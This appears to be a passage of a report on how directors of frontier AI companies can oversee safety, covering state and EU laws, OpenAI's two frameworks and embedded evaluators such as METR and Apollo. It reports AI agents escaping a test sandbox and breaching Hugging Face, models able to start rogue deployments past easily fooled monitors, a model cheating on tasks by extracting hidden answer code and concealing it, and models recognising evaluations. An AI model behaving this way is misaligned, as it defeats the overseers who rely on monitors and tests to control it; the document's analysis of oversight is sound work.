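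The Code also covers resources and risk culture. The people with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Leaders should explain the safety framework to employees, allow them to challenge decisions and avoid incentives that reward excessive risks. A board could check resources fairly easily by asking how many people work on evaluations and how much computing power they get. Culture is harder to check, though anonymous staff surveys can help.

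The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Code cannot change who elects the directors, so if SpaceX set up the committee that the Code describes, Musk would still choose its members.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices, but the law does not require a board committee or a vote by directors. Large developers must also let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had to rely on secret memos and disappearing emails for this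 kind of information. Directors now have a legal right to some of it, but they could wait as long as three months for a warning about a training run.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the highest European fine would be $600 million. Stelling and colleagues point out that it may not be clear what counts as a violation. According to Not For Private Gain, some people have already claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

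New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can sue them. Like California, New York lets each company design its own board oversight. New York's shorter reporting deadline may help directors indirectly, since a company that has to explain an incident to the state within three days will find it hard to justify taking longer to tell its board.

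Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Until then, the main evidence that a company follows its framework will usually be the company's own account. An auditor's report would give directors a second source, independent of management. How much it helps will depend on what the auditors examine. Anthropic's earlier policy promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but only to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made anyone safer. An audit with the same limits could confirm that all the paperwork was complete without detecting that a test was worthless.

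| | Governance rule closest to the board | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A board committee or other independent body oversees risk | The EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Directors receive whistleblowers' reports every quarter | The attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | The company publishes its safety framework | A state office and the attorney general |
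| Illinois, SB 315 | Outsiders audit the company every year from 2028 | Independent auditors |

The laws could also make directors more careful indirectly. Under Delaware's oversight duty, directors run the greatest risk when they ignore clear evidence that their company is breaking the law. Before 2026, breaking its own safety framework usually meant only that a developer had broken a promise, but now it may also violate California law. A report to the board about skipped tests therefore looks much more like a red flag. This reasoning does not apply to SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation.

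### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

A company that can be fined for breaking its published commitments has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's two frameworks are a good test of this. OpenAI wrote the *Preparedness Framework* voluntarily, and it uses the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026, to comply with California's law and the EU Code.

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down" version of the older one and lists four commitments that it considers missing. The wording of the two documents mostly supports the criticism:

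| Subject | Voluntary framework | Legal framework |
|---|---|---|
| Development of a model at the Critical level | Stops until adequate safeguards exist | No promise to stop development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations and can propose updates |
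| Models used inside the company | Covered | Covered only in some cases |

The second row is the clearest example. If OpenAI released a model without any outside tests, it could be breaking its voluntary policy. But it could hardly be breaking a statement that it "may" ask outsiders for help, so no regulator could fine it for skipping the tests.

The last row is less clear than the critics suggest. The legal framework covers some internal use when the danger is that a model will get around human oversight, which is roughly what happened before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could argue that it was testing the models rather than using them. A regulator might answer that an agent that reaches the internet and attacks another company is dangerous whether its developer calls the activity testing or use.

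OpenAI (2026) explained that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. On this account, the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties, so it need not contain everything. This reasonably explains why the documents differ, but it doesn't address the critics' main concern, that OpenAI can abandon the stronger commitments more easily than the weaker ones.

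The legal framework is also broader in some respects. The voluntary one defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal one covers an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, thresholds taken from California's law. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the voluntary framework does not track. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still at an early stage in measuring this risk. The law's specific requirements made OpenAI cover more, but the company kept its discretion where the law let it describe its own practices.

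The two documents also define the models they cover differently. The legal framework follows the laws in basing its definition partly on the computing power used to train a model. An efficiently trained model could therefore reach the *Preparedness Framework*'s highest level and still fall outside the legal definition.

The new rules have had a limited effect on OpenAI's boards. In the EU, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees risk because that subsidiary is legally the provider of OpenAI's models there. A subsidiary's directors are poorly placed to challenge the parent company that appoints them and trains the models, so the SSC would be a stronger choice. Under the legal framework, the SSC sees material changes to the document "for oversight", while OpenAI's legal department runs the process of updating it. Anthropic's board, by contrast, has to approve changes to its safety policy.

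A promise backed by a penalty may still protect the public better than a stronger voluntary one. No one could fine OpenAI, for example, for releasing Astra before updating its voluntary framework. Lawmakers could require companies to follow their voluntary policies, but companies might then weaken those policies or stop publishing them. It would be safer to write the most important commitments into the law, as California did with its figure of 50 deaths. A rule that outsiders must test every new frontier model, and that the directors must receive the results before release, would leave companies much less discretion than a policy that says they "may" do these things.

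## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until late 2026, most of the evidence that AI companies' directors received came from management. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but Anthropic and OpenAI have already given some outside evaluators continuing access inside the company. Earlier testers usually had only brief access to a nearly finished model.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. These tests can reveal a model's capabilities, but not whether training has taught it to hide misbehavior from the company's monitors. METR considers this impossible to check without deep access to internal systems.

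### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both backed the idea, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic announced its first team of such evaluators, from METR, on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

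Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops and desks, and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, privileged legal advice and details of how its models are built, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into each category, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out.

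METR published its first findings under high access on November 5, from work that had begun before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

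One of Anthropic's capability thresholds covers AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In August, the company's public Risk Report stated that AI had not yet sped up its research by that much. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

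METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public Risk Report could have thought the models were well below that threshold. Anthropic's directors probably knew otherwise, because company policy requires management to send them the report and the internal criticism of it.

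The public still can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers go faster. That is a good reason to keep it from competitors, but not from Anthropic's directors or the LTBT's trustees.

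It is unclear whether the board and the trust receive METR's unredacted findings. The trust could probably insist on seeing them, because it has a broad right to request information and must approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers.

METR's access also had limits. It could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. One is Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses adopt AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

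### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Most of the details in the table come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes OpenAI's descriptions.

| Assessor | Task | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Six staff for four months, two public reports |
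| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, one public report |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Help monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

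*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal, and can read the models' raw chains of thought. They have to ask for anything more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

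Critics worry most about the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

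In the summer of 2026, an outsider who could search OpenAI's Slack messages might have pieced together the problem that led to the Hugging Face breach, because different teams had each seen part of it. An outsider who could speak only to approved staff about one training run probably would not have.

OpenAI can ask the assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessment, described in Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to defend for a finding that managers ignored a warning. Apollo Research's terms forbid OpenAI from redacting something merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such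 limits publicly essential to the deal.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Some such rule is reasonable, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grievance. But it gives management a say over the evidence they are least likely to volunteer.

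Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task, by contrast, looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Goodfire's researchers may well make OpenAI's models safer, but directors shouldn't treat them as a check on management.

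One clear advantage of OpenAI's arrangement for its overseers is that Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the kind of prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, but the SSC will be able to read those findings. The committee could also strengthen Transluce's position by refusing to approve a release until the assessors had seen what they asked for.

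### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the largest banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but examiners have far more power, and a bank can't make them leave. Under federal law, an examiner can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If the examiner finds a serious problem, the regulator can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives.

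Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would treat some such relationships as conflicts of interest.

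Outside testing is voluntary. In September, for example, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

Gyges is right about METR's powers but goes too far in concluding that it can't be a meaningful check. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about an important threshold within weeks of the announcement. Bank examiners can't do this, because their reports go to the regulator and the bank's directors and stay confidential. METR's main power is publicity, which has more effect when a company is about to sell shares to the public.

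There is some evidence that examiners grow too close to the banks. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia University led an internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found its supervisors too deferential. Three years later the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had assigned to Goldman Sachs. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. Her case suggests that capture can also happen at the supervisor's office, since she worked on site at the bank and wanted to be stricter.

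Other research supports keeping supervisors close to the banks they oversee. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied banks whose federal regulator had closed a nearby field office. The banks took on more debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area. The study concerned local offices rather than supervisors working inside banks, but it suggests that supervisors learn things nearby that they miss from a distance, and that this can outweigh the danger of capture.

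The choice of supervisor matters too. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) examined state-chartered banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn. Federal examiners downgraded the banks' ratings almost twice as often. The paper found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State officials seem to have given more weight to the local economy.

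The main remedy for capture is probably a strong body outside the company that reads the evaluators' work and can send different people next time. Cooling-off periods also help. Federal law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the regulator, from working for a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods for its assessors. Colleagues at METR can challenge the METR team's conclusions, but no regulator backs the team. Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators.

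### An audit function that reports to the board

An internal audit department, the third of the three lines in ordinary risk management, would give directors another source of evidence. Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers should set one up. It would be independent of senior management and report to the board, usually through an audit committee, and employees could bring concerns to it.

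| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Law | Agreement with the company | The board's authority |
| Who can end the work | The regulator | Anthropic or METR | The board |
| What the public sees | Very little | Conclusions and some evidence | Usually nothing |
| After a bad finding | The regulator can order changes | METR can publish | The board can order changes |

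The board would approve the auditors' plan and could dismiss their head, so management could not narrow an awkward inquiry. The auditors would have no reason to redact anything in a report to directors. Unlike an assessor who leaves after six weeks, they would also stay at the company, so they could check six months later whether anyone had made a recommended change.

Much of the work doesn't require deep knowledge of AI. An auditor could pick ten security alerts at random and trace each one from the first person who saw it to the person who decided what to do. An auditor who did this at OpenAI in June 2026 might have found that on-call staff had let a test continue without telling the company's leaders about the agents' message board.

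Internal auditors also have weaknesses. They are employees, and at an AI company they would probably own shares unless the board paid them in cash. Few auditors could judge the quality of an alignment test, and the people who can are in great demand. Schuett therefore wanted internal auditors to coordinate with outside assessors. It would be sensible for METR or Apollo to judge the tests, and for auditors to check that the results reach the directors intact and that management acts on them.

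### What the evaluators have found

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether they could start a rogue deployment, meaning that they would keep running without the company's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

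80,000 Hours' May summary, *Landmark new METR report*, gives the conclusion that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. David Rein of METR, who worked inside Anthropic, found overly broad permissions, cloud jobs that nobody monitored and monitors that were trivial to fool. He also found that the models were very bad at key parts of the process, so they could not yet do meaningful damage.

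OpenAI's directors therefore had a public, independent warning about two months before the Hugging Face breach. A director could easily have found it reassuring, because METR thought the models were still too clumsy to do much harm. But the report also identified weaknesses that a company could fix before knowing how quickly the models would improve.

Independent review has also changed company documents. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the first version.

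It is harder for evaluators to measure capability when a model cheats. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, a measure called its time horizon. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

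| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range of the tests |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That may well have been correct, but the independent opinion relied partly on evidence from management, in the form of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

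Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitors caught it. This somewhat reassured METR, which thought the monitors would probably also catch something worse. METR added that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. A director who had read this warning would have been slower to trust the better record of Astra, Sol's successor.

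METR had praised OpenAI for extensive monitoring of internal use, but the company's monitoring did not cover the evaluations from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. An evaluator who relies on what a company shares may not learn what the monitoring leaves out.

### Models that suspect a test

Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The tests therefore contain very little evidence about how the model behaves when it isn't suspicious, although they don't show that it behaved well only because it was.

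Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and the model shows no suspicion in 40 of them. If it misbehaves in 1% of unsuspicious cases, they have about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of seeing no misbehavior in those 40. A clean result would therefore be very little evidence that the model behaves well. At the same rate, a company that gives the model a million real tasks a month could expect thousands of incidents.

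Embedded evaluators can avoid part of this problem because they can look at what a model did in ordinary work, outside of tests. Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If the second of these claims is false, the evidence for the first is much weaker, so directors should ask about the two together.

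### Why independent experts still disagree

Evaluators with no stake in a company and full access to its records could still reach different conclusions. In METR's study of Anthropic, for example, the main benchmark index suggested that capabilities were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same kind of data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.

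METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with them misleading. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

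These differences matter to a board whose threshold is two. Two careful, unbiased experts could disagree about how much margin remains, because one who trusts the 1.4 figure would see a good margin and one who trusts the 1.9 figure would see almost none.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the field began talking about auditing too early. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face complains that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

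Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that other researchers can argue over it and develop standards. This conflicts with the redactions at both companies. Directors are better placed than the public because they can ask two evaluators to examine the same unredacted material separately and then explain where they disagree. If the evaluators differ over how to count cheating, for example, the board can ask for both figures.

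### Staff who disagree with their company

Employees are the other source of evidence not prepared by management. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The group asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over safety, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. California law now requires some of these measures.

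The warnings have since become more serious. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic spoke out publicly, and Semafor reported that AI pioneers had reaffirmed one researcher's warning about human extinction. On November 24, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

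OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. In responding, neither company denied that the models are hard to control.

The Axios report concerns models that almost nobody outside the companies has seen, so directors should take it seriously. But the report's "many" employees could mean fifty people or a thousand, and an engineer who watched a model escape its sandbox knows more about it than a colleague who only heard about it. The employees also disagree about what to do, so a board can't simply adopt the staff's view.

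Directors can't learn much by counting the employees who speak up. Suppose 1,000 people work on a company's models. If a new model is safe, 2% of them will still think it too dangerous to release, and all 20 sign a letter. If it is dangerous, 10% will think so, but only one in five of those dares to sign, so the directors again receive a letter with 20 signatures. They also need to know how many worried employees stayed silent, and fear of dismissal raises that number. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns.

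A confidential survey would give directors a better measure of staff opinion. Everyone who works on a model could estimate the chance of a specific event, such as an agent getting past a security control in the next six months, before hearing what others think. The answers should go to the auditors or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), not to management. Directors could then see whether the people who tested the model were more worried than everyone else. After six months, they could also see whose estimates had been accurate and give those people's estimates more weight next time.

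Near-unanimous agreement among staff can also be misleading. Most of the OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter against the board could not have known what the directors knew about Altman.

When an employee warns of a danger, directors can ask what the employee saw personally and what someone else reported. Sutskever admitted that he had not paid enough attention to this distinction in his memo about Altman. If an employee says that agents reached the internet during a test that was supposed to be offline, an evaluator can check the logs, perhaps within a day. A forecast that a model will end in disaster may be correct, but nobody can check it that way. An employee who makes such a forecast may also have good evidence that can be checked, so a director should ask for it before dismissing the warning.

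The evaluators could check this if they were free to talk to the people who raise concerns. METR's team at Anthropic largely has this freedom. At OpenAI, the SSC could ask management to approve every employee in advance for confidential conversations with Apollo. The SSC could also show management's reply to the employees who raised a concern and ask them to mark the first statement they believe is false, so that an assessor would know where to start.
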